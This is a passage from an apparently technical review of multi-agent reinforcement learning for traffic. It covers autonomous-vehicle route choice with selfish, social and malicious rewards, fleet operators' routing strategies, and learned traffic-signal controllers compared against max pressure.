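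A sum of per-agent values, which VDN uses, cannot represent every set of rewards. Rashid and colleagues show this with a game in which one agent first chooses between two situations. In one, both agents always receive 7. In the other, they receive 8 if both pick action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Trained on random play, VDN estimated the reward of 8 at only 6.51, so it chose the guaranteed 7.

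Their own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ; s), where ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The condition requires that Q_tot never fall when one agent's value rises. This property, called monotonicity, lets each agent choose its own best action without looking at the others. The function f is a small neural network with no negative weights. Another network sets those weights based on the full state s, so an agent's value can count for more in some traffic conditions than in others. QMIX can represent the 8 correctly, because action B is better for each agent whatever the other does.

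Monotonicity also limits QMIX to representing value functions in which each agent's ranking of its actions stays the same whatever the others do at that moment. Congestion regularly violates this condition, since the best road for one car depends on which roads the others take. For example, two cars choosing between two identical roads might have a total travel time of 2 on separate roads and 4 on the same road. The closest monotonic fit gives the correct value for one of the two ways to separate and undervalues the other. This error is harmless here because the cars need only one good arrangement.

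In the climbing game, this restriction keeps VDN and QMIX from choosing the best pair of plans. If both lights try all three plans equally often, the closest sum gives A and A a value of −9.2 instead of 11, and C and C a value of 8.8 instead of 5, so VDN chooses C and C. QMIX would do the same. To make A the best plan for both lights, it would have to rate A against B at least as highly as B against B, although the true rewards are −30 and 7. The closest monotonic fit avoids such large errors by underestimating the reward for A and A. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) tries to correct this by giving more weight to the better joint actions during training, much as hysteretic Q-learning gives more weight to good results.

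## What happens when fleets of cars learn their own routes?

In simulations of real towns, cars that learn their own routes have sometimes been slower than human drivers and sometimes a few per cent faster. When they were faster, the remaining human drivers usually lost a little time. Most of this evidence comes from one research group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków.

### Four algorithms in three towns

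The group runs most of its experiments in RouteRL, its own software for simulating daily commutes in SUMO. AVs (in this section, vehicles routed by software) accelerate, brake and keep their distance as human drivers do, so any change in travel times comes from route choices.

Akman and colleagues tried RouteRL on a map of Manhattan. AVs had shorter average trips than human drivers with every reward they were trained on, but the advantage shrank when AVs rose from 12.5 to 20 per cent of the traffic.

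The URB benchmark is a harder test. It contains 29 road networks, 28 from the region around Paris and one from Ingolstadt, each with 205 to 6,924 trips. For the main tests, Akman and colleagues chose St. Arnoult (222 drivers), Provins (523) and Ingolstadt (1,035). AVs replaced 40 per cent of the drivers and trained for 6,000 days, then stopped learning for 100 test days. Each AV earned rewards for a short trip of its own under IQL and IPPO, and for a short average trip across the fleet under MAPPO and QMIX.

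The table shows the AVs' average travel time in the test, in minutes, for the best of three runs.

| How the AVs chose | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| At random | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Fastest route on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| *All drivers before the AVs came* | *3.15* | *2.80* | *4.21* |

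Only QMIX beat the human average, and it did so only in St. Arnoult, in two of three runs. Its best run saved the AVs about two seconds per trip. This saving is uncertain because the benchmark compares the AVs with the earlier average for all 222 drivers rather than with the drivers they replaced. If the replaced drivers had slightly shorter trips than the rest, the AVs may have gained nothing.

QMIX did worse than random choice in Provins, and IQL and MAPPO did no better than random in Ingolstadt. Akman and colleagues trained QMIX for 20,000 days, but it improved little. When they turned every driver in St. Arnoult into an AV, no algorithm matched the average that human drivers had achieved before.

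A simple rule that sends each AV along the route that would be fastest on empty roads did better than all four algorithms in every town. It takes no training and ignores all other traffic. It probably works well in the two French towns because few drivers compete for the same routes. The 222 trips in St. Arnoult have 215 different combinations of start and destination, and the 523 trips in Provins have 517. In Ingolstadt, 1,035 trips share 306 combinations, and the rule was slower than the human drivers had been, presumably because it put too many cars on the same roads.

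To learn well, then, most AVs in the French towns had to find one good route out of four and stay on it. The algorithms often failed to do this within 6,000 days, perhaps because so many other cars were experimenting at the same time.

The remaining human drivers did not benefit. Their average trip in the tests took about 3.25 minutes in St. Arnoult and 2.85 in Provins, three to six seconds more than the earlier average for all drivers. These times were nearly the same however the AVs chose their routes, so part of the difference may again come from comparing the remaining drivers with all drivers. In Ingolstadt, human travel times stayed within about a second of the old average, although Akman and colleagues write that human travel times rose in every case.

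Human drivers apparently fared much worse during training than under the final policies. URB measures the effect of training on them as the average difference between a driver's travel time during training and before the AVs were introduced. Human drivers lost 0.12 to 0.14 minutes per trip in St. Arnoult, 0.26 to 0.98 in Provins and 0.67 to 1.22 in Ingolstadt, depending on the algorithm. The largest loss was 73 seconds on a trip of about four minutes.

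But these training costs are inconsistent with the other results. The benchmark lists a cost of 0.55 minutes for human drivers in Ingolstadt under the empty-road rule, even though the rule involves no learning and their travel time was almost the same as before. The costs are therefore more useful for ranking the algorithms than for estimating lost time. They would matter only if the cars trained on real streets.

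### Selfish, social and malicious cars

Designers can give AVs aims other than a short trip. Akman, Psarou and colleagues compared six aims in a simulation of Csömör, a small town in Hungary (*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, 2025). The 1,200 drivers travelled from two origins to two destinations, with three routes between each pair. After 1,000 days, 377 of them switched to AVs, each using Q-learning with its own neural network. The remaining human drivers kept their habits for 3,000 days and then adapted to the AVs for another 2,000.

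Each AV tried to minimize a weighted sum of four travel times:

φ₁ · (its own) + φ₂ · (average AV) + φ₃ · (average human driver) + φ₄ · (average of everyone)

A selfish AV's reward depends only on its own travel time. A social AV's reward depends half on its own travel time and half on everyone's, and an altruistic AV's depends only on everyone's. For a malicious AV, φ₃ is −1 and the other weights are zero, so its reward rises when human drivers take longer. The table shows how average travel times changed from the human-only period to the end of the simulation, with a minus sign meaning shorter trips.

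| Aim of the AVs | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Social | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

Two other objectives gave almost the same results as selfishness. One counted the AVs' average travel time as well as the car's own, and the other rewarded the car for both a short trip and delays to human drivers.

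The social AVs behaved much like selfish ones, probably because a single car has so little effect on an average over many vehicles that it learns mostly from its own travel time (the credit assignment problem). Altruistic AVs, which have only the average to learn from, never learned to achieve their aim, and traffic as a whole became 7 per cent slower.

Malicious AVs also learned only from an average, but they did find a way to cause delays. On one of the four trips, they used the longest route more, which has priority at a junction near the destination, so cars on the other routes had to queue. The delays grew once human drivers began to adapt.

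The selfish AVs gained partly because the simulated human drivers chose their routes with some randomness, so an AV could beat them just by taking the faster route every day. The effect on human drivers varied a lot within the town, and some of their trips became faster.

In Csömör, each selfish AV considered only its own trip. An operator that controls a whole fleet might instead minimize the fleet's total travel time, and the effect then depends on the fleet's size. In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated such a fleet on two roads, with 1,000 drivers in total and humans who kept adapting. The operator didn't need to learn, since it could predict the human drivers' choices perfectly. A small selfish fleet put all its cars on the shorter road, which made its own trips faster and human drivers' trips slower. When the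 fleet's share of traffic exceeded about 25 per cent, both groups had shorter trips than before, and human drivers gained more than the fleet did.

This happens because a large fleet mostly delays itself when it crowds the shorter road, so the operator sends some cars by the longer one. If all drivers minimized their own travel time exactly, both roads in this model would take about 16.4 minutes. At the system optimum, the shorter road takes 12.1 minutes and the longer one 18.8, for an average of 14.8. As the fleet moves traffic towards the optimum, its own cars make many of the slow trips, and human drivers can use the faster road.

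### Charging cars for the delay they cause

The social reward in Csömör used an average that a single car hardly affects. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) replaced that average with the car's marginal cost, which they calculated by simulating the same day again without the car.

In this first version, published in October 2025, the hyperbolic tangent function capped each vehicle's contribution at one unit. A delay of 21 seconds therefore counted about as much as one of 3 seconds, and the marginal cost was roughly the number of vehicles the car held up. This version of the reward helped AVs learn faster at the crossing with 22 drivers.

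The researchers also ran a test in St. Arnoult with 111 drivers, ten of them AVs, and 300 days of training. Six of the ten AVs had shorter trips with the new reward than with a selfish one, and the ten together saved 7 seconds out of 1,855. All vehicles combined saved 5 seconds out of about 27,500, which is well within the variation between runs. The test was too small and too short to show much about a real town.

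In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues tested the idea properly in Ingolstadt and Provins. They removed the limit on each vehicle's contribution, so the reward for car i became

rᵢ = −eᵢ − β · mᵢ

where eᵢ is the car's own travel time and mᵢ is the total delay it causes all the others. With β = 0 the car is selfish, and with β = 1 it receives a difference reward based on total travel time. Human drivers first commuted for 300 days. The AVs then trained for 10,000 days while the human drivers stopped learning, and a 100-day test followed.

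With 40 per cent AVs in Ingolstadt, selfish AVs cut their own travel times by 3.7 per cent but increased those of other vehicles by 1.7 per cent. With β = 0.1, AVs cut their own travel times by 3.8 per cent and increased those of other vehicles by 1.1 per cent. Average travel time across all vehicles was 0.5 per cent lower with selfish AVs than before AVs were introduced, and 0.9 per cent lower with β = 0.1.

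On a four-minute trip, human drivers would lose about 4 seconds to selfish AVs and 2.5 seconds to the more considerate ones. This improvement is fairly clear, at about three times the standard deviation between runs. The AVs' extra gain is only 0.05 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the experiment mainly shows that the social term did not reduce their average gain.

Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the loss to human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points, but it cut the AVs' gain by 1.3 points and made traffic as a whole slightly worse than with selfish AVs. At β = 0.5, travel times worsened further for AVs and for traffic as a whole. The pattern was the same in Provins at higher weights, with a clear loss of overall performance at β = 1.

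This is surprising, because in theory the best weight is β = 1. On Pigou's two roads, cars with this reward stop joining the narrow road when about 1000/(1 + β) of them are on it. With β = 0.1, 909 cars take the narrow road and the total is 917 driver-minutes. With β = 1, 500 cars take it and the total is 750, which is the optimum. With β = 2, only 333 cars take it and the total rises to 778, because too many cars avoid the narrow road.

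Noise may explain why the best weight in Ingolstadt was so much smaller. The marginal cost adds up changes in the travel times of about 1,000 other vehicles, and in a detailed simulator, removing one car can make another miss a green light some distance away. A larger weight β gives these chance effects more influence on what the car learns.

### Fewer extra simulations

Calculating the marginal cost for 400 AVs training for 10,000 days takes four million extra simulations. URB's fastest runs in Ingolstadt took about 30 seconds per simulated day, and at that speed four million days would take one machine almost four years. The extra simulations are independent, so they can run in parallel on many machines.

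Psarou and colleagues tried to save time by calculating the marginal cost only for the most influential AVs and leaving the others selfish. They first simulated 800,000 combinations of routes. For each vehicle, they calculated the average total travel time when it took each of its four routes, then ranked the vehicles by how much these four averages differed. The table shows the results for Ingolstadt, again with 40 per cent AVs and β = 0.1. The number of extra simulations includes these 800,000 for the methods that need them.

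| AVs with the social reward | Extra simulations | Human drivers | AVs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| All | 4.1 million | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |
| Top 50% | 2.9 million | +1.17% | −3.78% | −0.81% |
| Top 40% | 2.5 million | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% |
| Top 10% | 1.2 million | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% |
| Random 10% | 0.4 million | +1.60% | −3.75% | −0.54% |

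Rewarding the top 40 per cent achieved about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers with 40 per cent fewer extra simulations. The value of the ranking is less clear. Rewarding the top 10 per cent was only 0.1 percentage points better for human drivers than rewarding a random 10 per cent, which is less than the variation between runs, and it needed three times as many extra simulations. The paper reports no test of a random 40 per cent, which would have been a more useful comparison.

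The selective version also raises a question of fairness. When only the top 10 per cent received the social reward, their trips became 0.2 per cent longer, while the other AVs' trips became 4.2 per cent shorter. Some of this gap may not be due to the reward, because influential vehicles may have less to gain anyway. Still, a passenger could reasonably ask why their car was one of the few trained to take other trips into account.

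### Why selfish cars did better in 2026

In URB's Ingolstadt tests, the AVs trained with IPPO took 12 per cent longer than human drivers had averaged earlier. In the 2026 tests on the same network, selfish AVs were almost 4 per cent faster than the drivers they replaced. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

The AVs in the 2026 study learned with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method. It uses only recent trips, which avoids the outdated data that can distort learning in IQL and QMIX. But IPPO also learns only from recent trips, and it failed in URB, so the algorithm can be only part of the explanation.

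The AVs also received more useful observations. In URB, an AV knew which routes earlier vehicles had chosen and had to learn how those choices affected its own travel time. In 2026, it received an estimate of the travel time on each route, based on earlier vehicles with the same start and destination. This should help in Ingolstadt, where several vehicles often make the same trip. But selfish AVs also gained in Provins, where hardly any two vehicles make the same trip.

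Training ran for 10,000 days instead of 6,000, but the extra time alone probably didn't cause the difference, because QMIX had gained little from 20,000 days in URB.

The way human drivers are simulated may matter more than any of these. URB's simulated humans always take the route they expect to be fastest, and after 200 days they are hard to beat. Those in the 2026 study choose with some randomness, so on some days they take a slower route. An AV that replaces such a driver can gain just by being consistent. The 2026 comparison is also fairer, because Psarou and colleagues measured AVs against the drivers those AVs replaced.

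Running REINFORCE with URB's human drivers would show how much of the improvement comes from better learning. Another useful test would compare the 2026 AVs with the empty-road rule, which beat every algorithm in URB. Until somebody does this, the 2026 results are good evidence that selfish AVs can harm other drivers and that a small social term reduces the harm, but weaker evidence that cars need reinforcement learning to find good routes.

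### The same commuters every day

In all these city tests, every vehicle makes the same trip at the same time each day. A car can therefore do well by memorizing one good route, but a real operator needs a policy that works for trips its cars have never made. Psarou and colleagues point out that people change their departure times, work irregular hours and sometimes stay at home. They add that a real network can offer as many as 10⁴⁰ feasible routes for a trip, compared with the three or four in these simulations.

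Another simplification in URB and the 2026 tests is that human drivers never change their habits. If AVs made a road slower, some people would leave it, which would probably reduce both human drivers' losses and the AVs' gains. The 1.7 per cent figure for Ingolstadt may therefore overstate the lasting harm. In Csömör, where human drivers did adapt, selfish AVs left them 0.7 per cent worse off. But adaptation can also make traffic worse. In the 22-driver experiment, it moved traffic towards the slower of two stable patterns.

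Finally, these tests have only one group of AVs, but a real city could have several competing fleets. Small fleets would probably behave more selfishly than one large one, like the ten companies on Pigou's roads. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *When Competition Helps* that competition can also be useful. They designed a mechanism in which competing route planners bring traffic to the system optimum, starting with Pigou's network.

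Without such rules, companies may have reasons to make traffic worse. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) studies an operator that wants as many customers as possible, in a city where drivers can join or leave the fleet at any time. If people differ in how much they like automated driving, the operator can attract more customers by making travel times unpredictable for drivers outside the fleet.

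*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) describes a simulation in which 200 drivers share two identical roads, and a road with q cars takes 5 · (1 + (q/100)²) minutes. Suppose all 200 belong to one fleet and the operator splits them evenly, so every trip takes 10 minutes. A customer who dislikes automated driving, so that each minute feels like 1.2, would rather drive independently, because 10 minutes in the fleet feel like 12.

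Now suppose the operator picks a road at random every morning, sends 140 cars there and puts the other 60 on the other road. The trips take 14.8 and 6.8 minutes. A customer who left to drive independently couldn't know which road would be fast and would average 10.8 minutes. The reluctant customer stays because he always gets the fast road, where 6.8 minutes feel like 8.2. Customers who enjoy automated driving, for whom a minute feels like 0.7, stay even on the slow road, because 14.8 minutes feel like 10.4. The operator keeps all its customers, even though the average trip now takes 12.4 minutes instead of 10.

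In simulations with one fleet, this kind of strategy won more customers than a split based on the system optimum. With two fleets, the results were mixed. The simulated operators followed fixed algorithms and knew each driver's attitude to automated driving, so it is still unclear whether a fleet would learn the strategy by itself. As a remedy, Jamróz and colleagues propose paying operators partly according to the average travel time of all traffic. In their model, this made the random strategies less effective while the fleets still competed.

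## How do traffic lights learn to work together?

Traffic lights in one city have no competing owners, so their learners can share a policy, a reward and observations. Any learning method has to beat max pressure, a hand-written rule that sets each light based on the queues around it and needs no training.

### One decision at one junction

The three-by-three grid in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* represents part of central Athens. Each light receives the 64 numbers about nearby traffic and another 15 about the signals at its own junction and its four neighbours. These 15 show which phase is on, how long ago it began and whether a change is under way.

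Two of the light's eight phases serve cars going straight on or turning right from opposite directions, and two serve left turns from opposite directions. The other four each give green to all traffic from one road. If the light picks the phase that is already on, nothing changes. Otherwise, it shows yellow and red for five seconds so that cars can clear the junction, except that movements that are green in both phases stay green. For example, when the light changes from "straight on from north and south" to "everything from the north", cars going straight on from the north don't have to stop.

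These lights can make a new decision every second, but Chu and colleagues chose an interval of five seconds. They explain that a longer interval makes a light slow to react, while a shorter one leaves too little time for computation and communication and may be unsafe. Each change in their system begins with two seconds of yellow, so a light that switched at every decision would show yellow 40 per cent of the time.

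Many real lights have less freedom. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* that most signal control methods run through the phases in a fixed cycle, and that lights also have to serve pedestrians.

The goal is to shorten trips, but travel time makes a poor reward. A trip passes many lights and may end minutes later, so it is hard to tell how much any single choice affected it. Designers instead use quantities that a light can measure right away. The simplest reward is minus the number of cars queuing at the junction. But a lone car in a side street adds only one to that number, however long it has waited. Chu and colleagues therefore also subtract 0.2 for every second that the first car in each lane has waited, so a half-minute wait counts as much as six extra cars in the queue. For the Athens lights, the program adds up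 the speed and queue scores from all nine junctions to get one team reward.

### Green waves and blocked junctions

Well-timed lights on a main road let cars pass one junction after another without stopping, which traffic engineers call a green wave. If the lights are 300 metres apart and cars drive at 10 metres per second, each light should turn green 30 seconds after the one before it. A light can't be timed this way without information about when the previous one turned green or about the cars coming from it.

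A green wave in one direction can delay traffic going the other way. Suppose the lights repeat every 50 seconds and give the main road 25 seconds of green. A car driving against the wave sets off just as its light turns green. It reaches the next light 10 seconds into the green and the one after that 20 seconds in, but it reaches the third five seconds after the green ends.

In heavy traffic, a queue can block the junction behind it. If each waiting car takes up 7.5 metres, 40 cars fill a 300-metre lane. After that, no more cars can enter the lane, even when the upstream light is green, and cars stuck in the junction may block the cross street too.

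A traffic light can also worsen congestion at the next junction long before a road is full. Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019), in *Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization*, simulated a main road that carries 700 vehicles an hour through two junctions. The cross street carries only 10 vehicles an hour at the first junction and about 600 at the second. The first light keeps its own queues shortest by leaving the main road green almost all the time, but this sends a steady stream of cars into the second junction. The two junctions together do better if the first light sometimes holds back traffic on the main road.

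### Max pressure

Max pressure deals with part of this problem by comparing the queue at a light with the queue on the road ahead. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north, with 3 cars on the road ahead, and 15 are waiting to go east, with 14 ahead. The pressures are 12 − 3 = 9 and 15 − 14 = 1, so the northbound cars get the green light even though their queue is shorter. If the eastbound cars got it, most of them would join another queue.

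The full formula allows for turns. The pressure of the movement from road l to road m is

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) · x(m, p)

Here x(l, m) is the number of cars waiting to go from l to m. The sum runs over the roads p that a car can take after m, and r(m, p) is the share of cars that take each one. Suppose a quarter of drivers turn left at the end of m and the rest go straight on. If 6 cars on m are waiting to turn left and 2 are waiting to go straight on, the light subtracts 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. The light multiplies each movement's pressure by the number of cars that can pass per minute of green, adds the results for all the movements in each phase, and picks the phase with the highest total.

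Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides invented the rule in 1992 to route data through radio networks. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues adapted it to traffic in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012), as Pravin Varaiya did independently in 2013. In both versions, max pressure is guaranteed to keep queues from growing without limit if demand is below the network's capacity, meaning that some signal plan could handle it. The rule works without advance knowledge of demand, and no light needs information from beyond the next junction.

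The proof follows the sum of the squares of all queues. When one northbound car moves on, the queues of 12 and 3 become 11 and 4, and the sum of their squares falls from 153 to 137. When one eastbound car moves on, 15 and 14 become 14 and 15, and the sum stays at 421. In general, moving a car lowers the sum by twice the pressure minus 2, so serving the highest pressure shrinks it fastest. Al Asif and colleagues give the resulting bound:

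average change in the sum of squares ≤ k − ε · |X|

|X| measures the overall size of the queues, and k and ε are positive constants. Once |X| exceeds k/ε, the sum of squares falls on average, so the queues can't keep growing. The guarantee doesn't promise short queues, though, because k/ε can be very large when demand is close to capacity.

The proof also needs some unrealistic assumptions. Queues take up no space, so a road can never be full. Cars have a separate queue for each turn and turn in fixed proportions, whatever the traffic. Changing the phase takes no time. Later versions relax some of these assumptions. One divides each queue by the number of cars its road can hold, so that a movement into a full road never has positive pressure. Another gives more weight to cars near the junction and has a similar proven guarantee for roads of limited length, provided that queues at the edge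 of the network can still grow freely.

Max pressure also ignores cars that are about to arrive. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cars waiting on the north–south road and one on the east–west road. The rule gives green to north–south, but if four more cars will arrive from the west within 30 seconds, east–west is the better choice. Its learners receive forecasts based on the planned routes in drivers' navigation systems. Since each light's choice changes when cars reach the next one, the program has to keep recalculating these forecasts. For New York, recalculating only the parts that a change can affect cut the time from 48 minutes to 0.6.

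### Learning with pressure as the reward

Researchers had traffic lights learning to coordinate before deep learning was applied to traffic. Bakker, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Traffic Light Control by Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gave lights information about congestion at neighbouring junctions and also let them coordinate their actions using an algorithm called max-plus. But coordinating this way takes a lot of computation in a large network. Four methods from 2019 avoided it, and later systems still build on them.

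*PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) kept the lights separate and changed the reward. Each light's reward is the negative of the sum of the absolute pressures at its junction, with every queue divided by its lane's capacity. A light therefore loses reward when it sends cars into a crowded road. Unlike max pressure, which picks the best phase for the moment, a learner can accept a worse result now for a better one later.

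Each light observes its current phase, the number of cars on each exit lane and the number on each third of every approach lane. In a test with steady one-way traffic through six junctions, each light learned to turn green about 30 seconds after the one before it, without exchanging messages. The lights gave 25 seconds to the main road and 15 to the cross street in each 50-second cycle. This timing matched the green wave that traffic engineers would calculate, which is optimal for such traffic, and none of the other methods did as well.

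Wei and colleagues also added the parts of the design one at a time. The table shows the average travel time in seconds on a six-junction road with heavy traffic.

| Design | Steady demand | Demand with a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Own queues only, mixed reward | 233 | 258 |
| + cars on exit lanes | 202 | 281 |
| + position of cars on approach lanes | 200 | 196 |
| + pressure as the reward | 160 | 185 |

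The pressure reward alone cut travel times by 20 per cent under steady demand and by 6 per cent when demand peaked. Adding information about the exit lanes improved results under steady demand but worsened them when demand peaked, although the paper describes each addition as an improvement.

The comparison with max pressure is less convincing. On Qingdao Road in Jinan, which has only three junctions in the test, cars took 567 seconds under max pressure, 317 under a fixed plan and 55 with PressLight. A tenfold difference on such a short road suggests a problem with the way max pressure ran there. Wei and colleagues also argue that an optimal policy for their reward keeps the throughput guarantee, but training may not find one. The reward is also the same for an empty road network and an evenly jammed one, since the pressure is zero in both.

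### Sharing information and rewards with neighbours

The method by Chu and colleagues, called MA2C, gives each light three things from its surroundings. It observes the traffic at adjacent junctions, scaled down by a factor α. It also receives the probabilities with which its neighbours chose their last phases. These tell it how the neighbours currently behave, which makes their learning less confusing (the problem of non-stationarity). Finally, its reward includes the rewards of other lights, discounted by distance:

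r̃ᵢ = Σ α^d(i, j) · rⱼ

The sum runs over all lights j, and d(i, j) is the number of roads between light i and light j. With α = 0, a light receives only its own junction's reward, and with α = 1 it receives the full global reward. Chu and colleagues used α = 0.75, which is closer to the global reward than it looks. For the light in the middle of a five-by-five grid, the weights add up to 13.1, so its own junction has 7.6 per cent of the total weight, compared with 4 per cent under the global reward.

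To test these additions, Chu and colleagues compared MA2C with simpler learners that also observed adjacent junctions but received the full global reward and no information about their neighbours' policies. In a simulation of 30 junctions in Monaco, the average delay per junction was 23.5 seconds with MA2C and 60.7 seconds with the simpler learners. The delay over a whole trip was 114 seconds with MA2C and 165 seconds with the simpler learners. The simpler learners also had a longer trip delay than a greedy rule that involved no learning and gave green to the phase with the most approaching cars, which had a delay of 144 seconds.

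This is a large effect, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the discounted reward from that of the information about policies. Later researchers have kept both. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) uses them to control traffic lights that clear the way for emergency vehicles.

### Letting the lights learn which neighbours matter

MA2C gives every adjacent junction equal weight. On a main road, however, data about the traffic approaching a light is usually more useful for controlling it than data about a quiet side street, and in the evening the main flow may come from the other direction.

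Wei, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *CoLight*, used a neural network technique called attention to learn these differences. One shared policy controls all the lights. For each decision, the network turns the traffic at a junction and its four nearest neighbours into five lists of numbers. It then calculates a score eᵢⱼ for how relevant junction j is to light i, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

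αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(eᵢₖ)

If a light's own junction scores 2, the one upstream scores 1 and the other three score 0, the weights are about 56 per cent for its own junction, 21 per cent for the one upstream and 8 per cent for each of the others. The network combines the five lists using these weights, then estimates the value of each phase. Repeating the process brings in information from neighbours' neighbours. After training, lights gave the most weight to their own junction, and more to upstream junctions than to downstream ones.

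Attention also solves a problem that arises when lights share a policy. If the inputs always list the neighbours as east, west, north and south, a light on an east–west main road should focus on the first two, and a light on a north–south main road should focus on the last two. A shared network has trouble learning both, but with attention the order of the neighbours doesn't matter.

Wei and colleagues' results, in seconds of average travel time, show how much this can matter.

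| Controller | Hangzhou (16 lights) | Jinan (12 lights) |
|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | 422 | 361 |
| Separate policies, own junction only | 345 | 326 |
| One shared policy, own junction only | 395 | 729 |
| One shared policy, neighbours in fixed order | 1,053 | 1,168 |
| CoLight | 297 | 291 |

Simply adding the neighbours' traffic to a shared policy made trips much longer. Sharing a policy didn't improve results by itself here either, but it was practical. A New York network of 196 lights was too large for the researchers to train a separate policy for each light on their machine. CoLight stays the same size however many lights it controls.

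### Tying each light's values to the whole network

Zhang, Yang and Zha took another approach to their two-junction problem. In their method, QCOMBO, each light learns values Qⁿ from its own reward, as an independent learner would. During training, a central network also learns the value Q of all the lights' actions together, based on a global reward. A penalty then pulls the two towards each other:

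penalty = λ · ½ (Q − Σ kₙ · Qⁿ)²

The weights kₙ are larger for well-connected junctions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the first light learns a high value for a steady green on the main road while the second junction fills up, the sum of the individual values rises above Q. The penalty then lowers the first light's estimate. The central network only has to evaluate the actions the lights choose, so it doesn't have to search all the combinations.

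Without the penalty, QCOMBO becomes independent Q-learning, so comparing the two shows what the penalty adds. On the two-junction road, the average queue was 1.1 cars with QCOMBO, 29.8 with independent learners and 25.2 with lights that changed at random. However, the independent learners' results had a standard deviation of 23 over five runs, so the penalty's main benefit may be that training fails less often. COMA, which compares each action with the light's other options, came close to QCOMBO on a two-by-two grid, with an average queue of 2.1 cars against 1.8.

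### CoordLight

*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas and adds a more detailed observation. The queue at the next decision equals the current queue plus the cars that join it minus those that leave. Most earlier observations describe the current queue well but include little about cars about to join it. CoordLight therefore records six numbers for each approach lane: the stopped cars, the cars entering the lane, the cars leaving it, all the moving cars, the distance from the end of the queue to the first moving car, and the number of cars close behind that car. For a junction with 12 approach lanes, the observation has 72 numbers.

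Every five seconds, each light goes through the same steps:

1. It receives its own 72 numbers and those of its four neighbours.
2. An attention mechanism weights the neighbours by their current relevance.
3. A network with a memory combines the result with what happened earlier.
4. The network gives a probability for each of eight phases, and the light picks one. If the phase changes, two of the five seconds are yellow.

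The reward is minus the number of cars queuing on the lanes into and out of the junction. Since a lane out of one junction leads into the next, a light gains nothing by moving a car from its own queue to its neighbour's.

During training, the critic also receives the phases that the neighbouring lights have just chosen, again weighted by attention. Suppose it estimates the reward still to come at −200, the light then receives a reward of −20, and the new estimate is −180. With a discount factor of 0.98, the result is −20 + 0.98 × (−180) + 200 = 3.6 better than the first estimate, so training makes the chosen phase more likely. Because the critic accounts for the neighbours' choices, training is less likely to penalise a light when the light upstream releases a long line of cars.

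Zhang and colleagues tested CoordLight in the simulator CityFlow on networks from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, with seven demand patterns based on real data. The table shows the average travel time in seconds for one pattern in each city. MPLight is the pressure-based method from *Toward A Thousand Lights*. SocialLight, by some of the same researchers as CoordLight, estimates each light's contribution to the traffic in its neighbourhood. DenseLight, whose figures come from its own paper, rewards lights for how closely cars keep to their ideal progress.

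| Controller | Jinan (12 lights) | Hangzhou (16 lights) | New York (196 lights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 346 | 359 | 1,507 |
| Max pressure | 274 | 349 | 1,180 |
| Max pressure with approaching cars | 254 | 319 | 1,060 |
| MPLight | 301 | 282 | 1,168 |
| CoLight | 276 | 297 | 1,222 |
| DenseLight | 227 | 272 | 803 |
| SocialLight | 218 | 289 | 772 |
| CoordLight | 199 | 251 | 748 |

Across all seven traffic patterns, trips took 14 to 37 per cent less time with CoordLight than with max pressure, and 3 to 13 per cent less than with SocialLight. In lighter Hangzhou traffic, CoordLight only tied with DenseLight. The older methods look much weaker than in their original papers. CoLight was slower than max pressure under three of the seven patterns, and MPLight was slower under five.

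Max pressure may have had a disadvantage in this test. If it also acted every five seconds, it could lose two of them to yellow each time the lights changed, and the rule doesn't account for this lost time. According to Al Asif and colleagues, the theory behind max pressure requires an interval as long as a car takes to drive down an empty road, which would be 30 seconds for 300 metres at 10 metres per second. An interval that long can be wasteful in light traffic, but one between 5 and 30 seconds might have helped.

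Zhang and colleagues also trained a new CoordLight policy for each demand pattern and tested it on that same pattern, whereas max pressure was not trained on any of them. The results therefore show how well CoordLight can do with traffic it was trained on, which is easier than handling an unusual day.

### How much of the gain comes from coordination?

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts matter by removing them one at a time and training each version on the busy Hangzhou pattern. Replacing the six numbers per lane with a simple count of vehicles made queues longer and more uneven. Without attention to the neighbours' traffic and without the memory, training soon settled on a much worse policy. Leaving the neighbours' actions out of the critic made training slower and less stable.

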